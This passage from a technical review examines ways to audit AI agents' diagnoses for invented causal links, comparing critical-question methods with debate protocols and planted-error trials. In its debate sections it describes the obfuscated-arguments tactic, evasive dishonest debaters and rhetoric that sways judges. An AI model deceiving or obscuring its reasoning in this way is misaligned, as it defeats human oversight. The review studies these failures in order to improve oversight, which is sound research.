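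The results in the middle columns are less stable. When Singh and colleagues asked the Claude models only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it was, the models flagged the same-scheme arguments less often than the benchmark's own sound texts. The language models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have hurt their performance. A better prompt or a newer model could fix some of the problem.

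For an audit, a recognition rate of 85.9% is encouraging, although the model that wrote the arguments had instructions to use a specific scheme, and an agent's diagnosis is unlikely to fit one so neatly. The fallacies, such as appeals to authority and slippery slopes, also came from online discussion, so the rate may not apply to arguments from correlation to cause. A program that recognised such arguments could retrieve the right list of critical questions. It shouldn't decide whether the argument is good, because it might flag every inference from timing to cause, including the correct ones.

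Mistakes in naming the scheme should do little harm, as long as the auditor asks the questions for every scheme that might fit.

### Recovering unstated warrants

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) turned the search for unstated warrants into a multiple-choice test. A model reads a reason and a claim, then picks which of two candidate warrants connects them. An item based on the checkout case might give the timing of the release as the reason, the release filling the pool as the claim, and these two options:

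- New releases often change how a program uses connections.
- New releases rarely change how a program uses connections.

Only the first leads from the reason to the claim.

Models soon did well on the test, but Niven and Kao (2019) found that surface cues accounted for a leading model's entire score. A surface cue is a feature of the wording that happens to correlate with the right answer. For example, if "rarely" appeared mostly in wrong options, a model could score well by avoiding options containing it, without reading the reason or the claim. A program trained on past diagnoses could also rely on surface cues if engineers had phrased the sound warrants differently from the unsound ones.

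The format is also limited for an audit because one of the two options is always right, but a diagnosis may have no good warrant. Newer models, such as those in Gupta and colleagues' study, can write warrants freely instead of choosing them, which brings back the risk of charitable repair.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) limits such repairs in its annotation of political tweets for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. Annotators may mark a missing premise only if they can identify the scheme and show how the tweet fits it. This rule should stop them from adding premises on a hunch, but an auditor who followed it could still repair the checkout diagnosis, because an invented causal link can fit a scheme.

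### Noticing that a warrant is incomplete

An audit needs a program that notices gaps in an agent's stated reasoning. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on decisions that apply written rules to a case. The rules came from policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transaction rules.

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, two model responses correctly reject a claim, but the first does so on the wrong grounds. It rejects the claim because the claimant missed a deadline, overlooking a valid waiver of that deadline. The second notices the waiver and rejects the claim because it isn't covered. Zhao and colleagues use Toulmin's word "warrant" more broadly than the rest of this audit does, for all of the stated support that connects the rules and evidence to the decision.

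Six models each answered 904 prompts 16 times, giving 86,784 responses. A language model then extracted what each response said about the rules, conditions and evidence. It did not see the reference solution and was told not to fill gaps. An ordinary program compared the extracted statements with the reference. Three experts reviewed a sample of the responses, and their combined judgement matched the automatic labels for 87% of the sample (a kappa of 0.74).

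On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete warrants. The rate ranged from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the weakest, and the larger model in each family did better than the smaller one. Asking the models to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the rate by only about 2 percentage points when they wrote in prose and about 1 point when they filled in fields.

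An argument with an incomplete warrant can still be good. If a claim fails on one condition, a model can reasonably stop checking, but the benchmark still counts the other required conditions as missing. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure part of this effect by ignoring failures to combine all the conditions, and the average fell only to 35.7%. Even so, some of these responses would satisfy a reasonable reader.

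Zhao and colleagues then tested whether eighteen existing evaluators could distinguish complete warrants from incomplete ones. Fifteen were language models used as judges, and three were models trained to score responses. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen complete response higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Among correct answers, the best evaluator reached 57.26%, compared with 50% for guessing.

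The evaluators did better when the set included wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 70.54% on all responses but 55.99% on the correct ones. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as incomplete, so a judge can get credit just by noticing that an answer is wrong. That doesn't help an auditor when an agent names the right service but invents the causal path from it.

Zhao and colleagues improved a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on their warrant labels, after which it reached 69.24% on correct answers. The same model reached 58.87% when trained only on whether answers were right. Much of the improvement therefore came from the labels, which suggests that judges could learn to notice gaps if their training data marked the gaps.

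The trained model is still not accurate enough to work alone. At the threshold Zhao and colleagues used, it caught 33.6% of the incomplete warrants and passed 84.2% of the complete ones. If 40 out of 100 correct answers had incomplete warrants, the model would flag about 23 answers. Roughly 13 of those flags would be right, and it would miss the other 27 incomplete warrants. A team could use it to decide which diagnoses to read first, but not which ones to skip.

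RGDT-Bench tests the application of rules, not causal claims. Diagnosing a failure is harder in one respect, because the benchmark gives models the rules they need, whereas a diagnosing agent has to find its own rule and someone has to back it. A complete warrant on the benchmark also has to agree with a reference solution, which an auditor of a new incident doesn't have. An agent could invent a causal link and state a rule, a condition and some evidence for it, leaving no gap for a judge to notice.

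Fault injection might make similar training possible for diagnoses, because researchers could label each causal step in an agent's explanation as supported or not and train a judge on the labels. The judge would need the telemetry as well as the explanation, or it would learn only what a well-supported explanation sounds like.

### Generating critical questions

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that is the most direct test of automatic questioning. Thirteen teams built systems that read a passage of argument and wrote three critical questions about it. The passages came from American presidential debates, a BBC radio programme on moral questions, Reddit, and public comments on airline rules. Teams developed their systems on 186 passages, and the organisers tested the systems on another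 34.

A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage. It was unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to challenge any of them, and invalid if, for example, it had nothing to do with the text or criticised a position the speaker didn't hold. Calvo Figueras and Agerri report that the journalists and fact-checkers who labelled the reference questions found these distinctions difficult, and that their agreement in the final trial round was only 0.54 (kappa).

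The winning team's system, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, used GPT-4o to write eight questions per passage, four with the relevant argumentation schemes in the prompt and four without, and then to judge them and choose the best three. Of the 102 questions it submitted, 69 (67.6%) were useful. The second-placed team had 64 useful questions, and the better of the organisers' two simple baselines had 54. Current models would probably do better than these older systems.

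The automatic scoring had given the winner only 50.0%. It compared each new question with the reference questions and gave no credit when none was similar enough, so people had to judge the unmatched ones. Many of these were useful questions that nobody had thought of before. Automatic scoring can therefore underrate a system that asks original questions, which may be the ones an auditor most needs.

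Models seem to be better at writing useful questions than at recognising them. In tests with small open models, the team had one model write eight questions and compared three ways of choosing three:

| Who chose the questions | Useful |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.9% |
| Gemma 2, acting as judge | 59.3% |
| An ideal judge that already knew the labels | 93.5% |

There were nearly always enough useful questions, but the judge did little better than chance at picking them out. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found the same weakness when they asked models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. The models' agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. One team in the competition had two models debate whether a question was useful and a third decide, which worked less well than asking a single model.

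An audit can largely avoid the problem because it isn't limited to three questions. If each answer takes a minute to look up, the auditor can ask all eight. Choosing which questions to ask matters more when an answer requires a rollback or a replay, and a person should make that choice.

### Template questions and free questions

A program can also produce critical questions by filling in a scheme's standard templates, but this is difficult to automate fully. In *Critical Questions Generation*, a person had to identify the words for each gap and correct the grammar of 39% of the resulting questions. Ten others made no sense and were discarded.

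The two language models in that study needed even more supervision, since only 28% of the 495 questions they wrote were both relevant and valid. The template questions were also more often about the connection between premises and conclusion (27%, compared with 21% of the models' valid questions), which is where an invented link would be in a diagnosis.

The winning team tested whether it helps to show a model the schemes, again with small models:

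| Prompt for the model that wrote the questions | Useful questions after selection |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All relevant schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 51.6% |
| One prompt with schemes and one without | 62.4% |

Mixing the two approaches worked best, and 81% of the questions the judge selected were written with schemes. The smaller differences may not mean much, because the automatic scoring couldn't evaluate a quarter to a third of the selected questions.

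*Webis at CQs-Gen 2025* (Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that came fifth in the competition without using schemes. The team left them out partly because prompts based on Walton's questions often made the output rigid and formulaic. They also say that these prompts performed worse in early tests, but their reported Gemma 2 scores are the same with and without schemes on the main development set (0.72) and higher with schemes on a small sample. The lack of variety is therefore the better reason. Calvo Figueras and colleagues saw the same trade-off across the competition, where two of the highest-scoring teams that used schemes had the least varied questions.

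Models can also write formulaic questions without using schemes. In Calvo Figueras and Agerri's tests, half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two patterns, one of which was to ask what evidence the speaker gives for a certain claim. That question is useful when the claim is that the deployment leaked connections, but it wastes time when the claim is that checkout slowed, which nobody doubts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on a similar pattern but was better at choosing which claim to ask about, and it had the highest average score of the eleven models.

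In *Mind_Matrix at CQs-Gen 2025*, Mahmud, Hossain and colleagues (2025) report that people rated 57 of their 102 submitted questions useful, 27 unhelpful and 18 invalid. Some were too vague, and others repeated one another in slightly different words. An unhelpful question wastes a little of an auditor's time, but an invalid one can mislead. In one passage from the competition, Hillary Clinton talks about a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing details.

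A generated question about a diagnosis can introduce an invented claim in the same way. The question "Why did the refund handler fail to close its connections?" presupposes that there is a refund handler and that it left connections open. An agent may accept both and explain the failure, and the audit record will then contain a second invented link. Before putting a generated question to the agent, the auditor should check that everything the question presupposes appears in either the diagnosis or the system's records.

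## How debate protocols compare

In a debate protocol, a second AI system wins by exposing an invented causal link, whereas a program that writes critical questions gains nothing when a question exposes one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to train AI systems whose answers they can't check unaided.

### Two players and a weaker judge

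The basic game has four steps:

1. Both players receive a question.
2. Each player states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the player who said the most useful true thing.

The game is zero-sum, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying in it is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and training should push both players towards it. Developers could then use a trained player's answers without holding a debate. An auditor would instead use a debate to test one finished diagnosis, and the players may never have had such training.

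The judge has to follow only one line of argument. Suppose a player gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. It must also say how many primes are in the lower half, which fixes the number in the upper half. At least one of these two counts is wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and the players divide it again. After about twenty divisions, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect players, a judge who can check only simple claims could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

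The experiment in *AI Safety via Debate* was much simpler. A small neural network, trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. The network then judged debates in which one player argued for the true digit and another for a false one, with each revealing three pixels. It sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

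An audit can copy this rule by making the agent state its mechanism before anyone questions it. Otherwise the agent can change its explanation from "leaked connections" to "slow payments" once the records are available. The players also couldn't forge pixels. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the players can't fake the evidence they reveal, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if no one ever shows the coin.

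### Attacking the leak

In the checkout case, an opponent with access to the records might first point out that the pool began to fill before the release. The agent could reply that the leak took the last few connections. The opponent would then produce the list of programs connected to the orders database, which doesn't include the payment service. The judge then only has to decide whether the payment service ever connected to that database, which requires very little knowledge of connection pools.

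This attack works because the opponent has the records and knows which one to show. Without the records, it could only object that nobody has demonstrated a leak. The agent might answer with the story about the refund handler, and the judge would have only the two written arguments to compare.

The choice of question also matters. If the players debate whether the release or a rush of customers slowed checkout, both answers are wrong, and a judge who has to pick one will endorse an invented causal link. A player can also win a debate about the root cause by naming the right service but making up the causal path from it. For an audit, the players should debate one link at a time, and the judge should be able to rule that nobody has shown the link.

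### When nobody can find the false step

The opponent in the prime-counting game can always tell which half of the range is wrong, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which it can't. A dishonest player claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The player divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains none. The opponent can quickly test whether the number is prime, so it knows that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, it would have to factor the number, which neither player can do in the time available. Whichever interval the opponent picks will probably contain no factor, and the judge will see a claim that passes every check.

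This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to Beth Barnes (2020). They say it arose naturally in her experiments, so a debater may discover the tactic without knowing the theory. Henselmans and colleagues cite the same line of work, by Barnes and Paul Christiano, for a simpler tactic in which dishonest debaters avoided committing themselves and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument.

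Suppose an incident report has forty links and one is false. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because a rollback changed nothing, but doesn't know where the error is. If it disputes one link at random, it has a 1 in 40 chance of choosing the false one, and if it disputes ten, a 1 in 4 chance. In software, someone can often look up all forty. The problem is worse when each link takes a lot of work to test, or when the agent can keep splitting its links into smaller ones.

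An audit that requires evidence for every link avoids part of this problem, because the auditor doesn't have to know which link is false. The auditor will mark the false link as unsupported, but will do the same to any true link that lacks evidence, so a long, honest diagnosis could fail too.

### Letting the opponent doubt without finding the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the game so that the opponent can win without locating the false step. One player, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

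1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, the estimator gives new probabilities, and the process repeats.
5. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

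The prover scores by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither player knows which one it is. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Nine of these estimates are then off by only 0.1, so the prover can't point to a large error and scores very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game. They also prove that an estimator can on average hold its own against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. The first result needs two assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion that its argument raises, and the argument must be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, stability requires that:

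> Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ (rho) means a sturdier argument. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of these favorable studies to eliminate their majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

A propagation path is less sturdy because every link has to hold. If a fault passed through ten links, each with a 1% chance of error, the whole path could be wrong up to 10% of the time, so ρ is 10, the number of links. The number of debates needed before training has a noticeable effect grows with ρ and with the number of levels. A simple chain needs roughly as many debates as it has links, which is no better than disputing links at random. The protocol should help more with a single link that several independent comparisons support.

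It also rejects correct arguments that are too unstable. The prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026. The result is mathematical and holds on average over many questions, so it can't certify any single diagnosis. It also assumes that a human can judge the last claim, and in the checkout case judging it still requires the connection records.

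### Experiments with language models and people

In the best-known test of debate, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. In a second condition, a single model advised the judge and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

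| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but less often when the single adviser was more persuasive. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's defence of its own diagnosis, since the agent is in the adviser's position.

Verifying a quotation shows only that the sentence is in the story. The opponent has to ask whether it supports the answer. Likewise, verifying the facts cited in the checkout diagnosis doesn't show that they support the diagnosis.

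Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions per task and language models in every role. Debate again beat a single adviser on all nine. When only the debaters could read an article, judges did better with debate than alone, but not as well as when they could read the article themselves. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

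An auditor who can read the relevant records should probably do that before turning to debate. Debate is more useful when there are too many records to read and two opponents can find the few that matter.

Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to an audit. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. That tradeoff is probably acceptable in an audit, since an engineer can look further into a true causal link that was rejected but has no reason to recheck a false one that was accepted.

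These results may still overstate how well debate works. Most of the experiments made one debater argue for an answer known to be wrong, and Henselmans and colleagues point out that this weakens the debater. They cite a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues that found models less persuasive when arguing for an incorrect position. An agent that has misread the telemetry defends its own conclusion, so it may be harder to beat. The 2024 models are also several generations old.

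### Debates about who did it

A more recent experiment comes closer to diagnosis, because its judges had to work out who was responsible. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. In each, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both could use only facts from the story, so the second model had to connect true facts to the wrong person.

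The researchers produced 68 debates. In 64 of them, one side used a rhetorical technique: early framing, extra length, jargon or fallacious reasoning. The fallacies included *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the inference that one event caused another because it came first. Each of 369 people read one debate, named the culprit and received a small bonus if they were right.

On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. For fallacies alone the estimate was 7.1 points, but too few people judged those debates to rule out chance. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

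The judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, not much better than chance. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. The innocent suspects were also the ones readers had most often thought guilty, and no group judged the stories without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate helped.

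Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. The focus on physical evidence may not explain the difference, since that evidence may have pointed more clearly to the culprit in the easier stories.

### Debate and critical questions side by side

| | Critical questions | Debate |
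|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objections | The auditor, mostly from a standard list | The opponent |
| Neither side has evidence | The link is unsupported | The judge usually has to pick a winner |
| What the judge does | Checks each answer against evidence | Compares two competing cases |
| Both sides share a false belief | The question still comes up, but the agent may answer it wrongly | The opponent doesn't object |
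| What drives the cost | The number of links and questions | The number of rounds |
| What remains afterwards | A verdict and evidence for each link | A transcript of the points in dispute |

Henselmans and colleagues note that critical questions belong to a scheme, so the objections an arguer must answer depend on the argument it chose to make, unless the auditor uses every scheme that fits. An opponent in a debate can ignore the agent's framing and raise something that isn't on any list, such as the report job. But the opponent will choose whatever is most likely to persuade the judge, which may not be the most important weakness, while an auditor working through a list also asks the dull questions.

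Debate in its usual form handles missing evidence badly. Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all gave the judge two answers, one of which was right, so we can't tell from their results what happens when the records can't settle a question. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a player that admits ignorance, but only if it can show that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a player could win any debate by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

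Shared mistakes are a problem for both methods. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both players so that they are equally strong. If that model misreads which service called which, both players may make the same error, and neither would point it out to the judge. A critical question about the direction of causation would at least raise the issue. Using a different model as the opponent may help if it makes different errors, but checking the call records is more reliable.

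Debate can save the judge much of the time needed to audit a diagnosis. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words. The earlier list for the checkout diagnosis had fifteen questions for two links, and at that rate a diagnosis with forty links would need 300 answers. A debate about the same diagnosis might end after six statements, but it would leave most of the links undiscussed. The opponent's silence about those links is good evidence that they are sound only if the opponent had the relevant records, could find any errors and had room to raise them.

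### Removing arguments from a discussion

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses a discussion after it has taken place. Several language models answer a question and argue for and against each answer. Another model, the orchestrator, gives each statement an initial score from 0 to 1. The system arranges the statements in a tree, where each one supports or attacks the one above it, and calculates how strong each answer is. It can then cut a statement's connection to the tree and recalculate an answer's strength. The difference shows how much the answer depended on that statement.

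Here is a constructed example with the system's default scoring rule. The answer is "the release filled the pool", with an initial score of 0.5. Two statements support it, "the new code leaks connections" (0.8) and "the release came just before the pool was full" (0.4). One attacks it, "the pool is often full in the afternoon" (0.3). The rule first combines the supporting statements, then uses the difference between support and attack to move the answer's score:

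> Combined support = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88
>
> Strength = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.88 − 0.3) = 0.79
>
> Strength without the leak = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.55

Removing the statement about the leak lowers the strength by 0.24, while removing the one about timing lowers it by only 0.04, so the conclusion depends mostly on the leak. But nothing leaked in the checkout incident. The calculation can't show this because it changes only the statements in a discussion, unlike the rollback, which changed the software. The 0.24 is a causal effect on the program's score, and it would be the same if the leak had been real.

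Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are internal to the system and don't show whether a decision matches external reality. As a remedy, they have the orchestrator reread the arguments and a compressed transcript, without seeing the calculated strengths, and give a separate verdict. That verdict still depends on the discussion, so if every model in the discussion accepted the leak, the orchestrator would probably accept it too. In their main tests with the default rule, this step never changed accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.

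The discussions did somewhat better than simpler methods. On 250 murder mysteries, the system was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the same model answering directly and at best 63.2% for a vote among three separate answers. Jin and colleagues also gave the system a made-up report of a ransomware attack containing four planted inconsistencies. Three small models in discussion found all four and classified the report as fabricated, while one of those models working alone and two larger models classified it as real. The test used only one report, so a system that classified every report as fabricated would also have passed.

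The calculation is most useful to an auditor for setting priorities. In a long discussion, it can identify the statement that contributes most to the conclusion, so the auditor can look for evidence on that one first.

### Critical questions as moves in a debate

The two methods can also work together. McBurney and Parsons's requirement that designers specify which moves each side may make suggests a way to do it, with the critical questions as the opponent's permitted moves. For a diagnosis, the rules might be:

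1. The agent commits itself to one link, its mechanism and the records that support it.
2. The opponent, which has its own access to the records, picks a critical question or writes a new one.
3. If the question introduces a new claim, such as a rush of customers, the opponent has to cite a record for it.
4. The agent answers and cites a record too.
5. The judge opens the cited records and decides whether they settle the question.
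6. The auditor asks any standard questions that the opponent skipped, then marks the link as supported, unsupported or contradicted.

Using an opponent together with the list of critical questions covers objections that either would miss alone. Each answer needs a supporting record, so fluency counts for less. The auditor can reduce other effects of presentation by limiting statement length and presenting the debate in both speaking orders, as Khan and colleagues did with their model judges. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but haven't tested whether this helps.

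These rules would not remove a mistake that both models share, and the opponent could still waste time on a diagnosis with too many links to check. The rules also have not been tested together.

None of the studies discussed here applies both debate and critical questions to the same diagnoses. Their results can't be compared either, because Khan and colleagues counted how often judges chose the right answer, while Henselmans and colleagues graded how well models defended verdicts on dilemmas that have no right answer. Henselmans and colleagues designed their method for such dilemmas partly because researchers need a known answer to tell whether a debate has worked. Injecting faults would give researchers a known answer, and they could then score both methods on the causal links as well as the root cause.

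## Measuring whether the audit is reliable

Researchers could test the audit by adding invented causal links to diagnoses of faults whose true course they know, then counting how many an auditor finds. Nobody appears to have published such a test with the causal and abductive critical questions. Chang and Chang plan a benchmark for their record format but report no results from it. The closest evidence comes from planted errors in mathematics and from a system that checks claims about real incidents.

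### Planted errors in mathematics

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started from 450 model-written math solutions in which people had marked every step correct. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed, for instance by swapping two quantities or misapplying a rule.

Three judge models then did two tasks. In one, they read a solution up to a given step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, they read the whole solution and named the first faulty step, or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike also gave the judges the original solutions to measure false alarms.

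| Judge | One step: caught | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: reported an error when there was one | Whole solution: reported an error when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The high catch rates came with many false alarms. GPT-4.1 reported an error in 89% of the faulty solutions, but also in 55% of the flawless ones. The judges also often pointed to the wrong step. The best of them, o4-mini, identified the altered step in 68.0% of the faulty solutions, and DeepSeek in 55.8%.

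All three judges separated good from bad more reliably when given one step at a time than when given a whole solution. This gives some support for splitting a diagnosis before checking it, although the whole-solution task was also harder because the judges had to locate the error.

Adding more judges may help less than it seems, because the three judges tended to miss the same errors. All three caught the altered step in 79.8% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, that figure would be about 72% (0.827 × 0.947 × 0.920).

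The judges also had trouble noticing gaps. When Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

An auditor would probably do worse on diagnoses than these judges did on mathematics, because a reader can find a wrong mathematical step by working it out, while the false checkout diagnosis reads just as well as a true one. But the judges are now old, and they had no records to consult and no list of questions.

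### Verdicts on claims about real incidents

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, tested a procedure closer to the audit's final step. Their system breaks each candidate explanation of an incident into claims, sends specialised agents to look for evidence, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. On 66 real incidents, the average score for the final answer was 57.7 with this procedure and 51.0 for the same system without it. The score for the diagnostic process was 50.5 with the procedure and 44.0 without it.

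The full system also used about 42% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so part of the gain may come from investigating for longer. The incidents contained no planted links, so the scores don't measure how many invented links the system caught.

Its ranking rule would be risky in an audit. An explanation gains a point for each assessment that supports one of its claims and loses a point for each that contradicts one. An assessment of "insufficient" leaves the score unchanged. The checkout diagnosis could therefore gain three points because the release, the full pool and the slowdown all happened, and lose none for the unsupported link between the release and the pool. Bi and colleagues have separate rules that should stop the system from declaring a case resolved while important evidence is missing. The system declared 61 of the 66 cases resolved.

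### A trial with planted links

The missing trial needs incidents for which someone has recorded each step of the fault's path. Several collections could supply them:

- Lu and colleagues have 500 annotated graphs, and 57 further incidents in which the telemetry supports every step of the path.
- Kwok and colleagues derive the true chain mechanically from records of which table feeds which.
- *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) includes 400 cases from a diagnosis competition, and calls for labels that give both the fault's path and the evidence for each diagnostic step.

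The original OpenRCA benchmark is unsuitable for the trial because it labels only root causes. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) studies agents' mistakes on it by giving a model the right answer and having it reconstruct the reasoning that leads there. A model given the answer could invent links to reach it, so the trial shouldn't use such reconstructions as its answer key.

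The researchers would then write two versions of each explanation, changing only the causal link. For the checkout incident, a sound version might be:

> "A report job started at 13:54 and filled the orders pool. The payment release went out at 14:02. Checkout slowed at 14:05."

The altered version would be:

> "A report job started at 13:54. The payment release went out at 14:02 and filled the orders pool. Checkout slowed at 14:05."

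Both versions contain the same names and times, so an auditor who looks those up will find no difference. Other alterations could reverse a causal link or give it a false mechanism.

A trial with only true and false links would be too simple, because an agent can also be right by luck. The answer key therefore has to cover what the records show and whether the agent looked at them:

| The link | The agent's log | Correct result |
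|---|---|---|
| True, and the records show it | The agent opened those records | Supported |
| True, and the records show it | The agent never opened them | Supported, with a note that the agent hadn't checked |
| True, but the available records can't show it | The agent had nothing to open | Unsupported |
| False, and the records show that | The agent missed or misread them | Contradicted |
| False, but the available records can't show that | The agent had nothing to open | Unsupported |

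The researchers can create the third and fifth kinds by withholding the relevant traces from everyone. The true but untested links are needed because an audit that called every unchecked link false would otherwise look excellent.

The wording must not reveal which links were altered. If a model writes the false links and people wrote the true ones, an auditor might learn to recognise the model's style. The same model should therefore rewrite both versions. To test the wording, the researchers can give another model the explanations without any records. If it can tell altered links from sound ones better than chance, the text contains clues and needs rewriting.

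The auditors should not know which fault the researchers injected, which links they altered, or how many they altered. Some explanations should contain no invented links and others several, so that auditors can't stop after finding one. The person who plants the links shouldn't audit them, and whoever scores the verdicts shouldn't know which method produced them. Renaming the services would also help, because a model's training data may include a public benchmark.

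Planted links may be easier or harder to find than those that agents invent. A second set of explanations should therefore come from real agent runs, with people labelling each link. Riddell and colleagues' labelled failures could help researchers choose those runs, but their labels cover whole runs, so the individual links would still need labelling.

### What to compare the audit with

The full audit takes a lot of work, so the trial should also show which parts are worth keeping. It could compare six methods:

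| Method | What the auditor does | What a result as good as the full audit's would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Checks each link against the records | The rest of the procedure is unnecessary. |
| Splitting alone | Writes out claims, data and warrants, then gives verdicts | Finding the missing warrant is enough. |
| Questions alone | Answers the causal and abductive questions | The questions already lead the auditor to the right evidence. |
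| Evidence checks alone | Checks timing, baselines, traces and peers, and intervenes where possible | The auditor doesn't need argumentation schemes. |
| Debate | Judges two models that argue about each link | An opponent can replace the list of questions. |
| Full audit | Splits, questions and checks | |

Every method should use the same model, records and budget, and the debaters' queries must count towards that budget. Otherwise a method could outperform the others just by making more queries, as may have happened to some extent with Bi and colleagues' system.

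A useful extra condition would have auditors use the questions without access to any records. They could judge only whether an answer sounds right, so they should catch few of the planted links. If they caught many, the most likely explanation would be that the wording still contained clues.

The most important comparison is with an auditor given only a plain instruction, such as "check each link", because that takes almost no effort to write. A capable model given this instruction may open the call records, notice the timing and consider rival causes without a list of critical questions. Doing better than an auditor with no instructions therefore doesn't show that argumentation schemes help.

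### What the error rates would mean

Suppose the trial includes 200 links, of which 40 are invented, counting those that are true by luck. An audit flags 80% of the invented links and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Not invented | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Of the 48 flags, 32 (67%) are correct. Eight invented links pass the audit, so a link that passes has about a 5% chance of being invented, compared with 20% before the audit. An engineer still shouldn't treat a passed link as certain.

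The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common invented links are. If only 10 of the 200 links were invented, the same audit would raise 8 correct flags and 19 false ones, so only 30% of its flags would be correct. A trial that plants many invented links can make flags look more trustworthy than they would be in daily use. The researchers should report the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that a team can combine them with the share of invented links in its own agents' diagnoses.

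False alarms also add up over a long explanation. If the errors are independent, the chance that the audit wrongly flags at least one link in a sound explanation with four links is:

> 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

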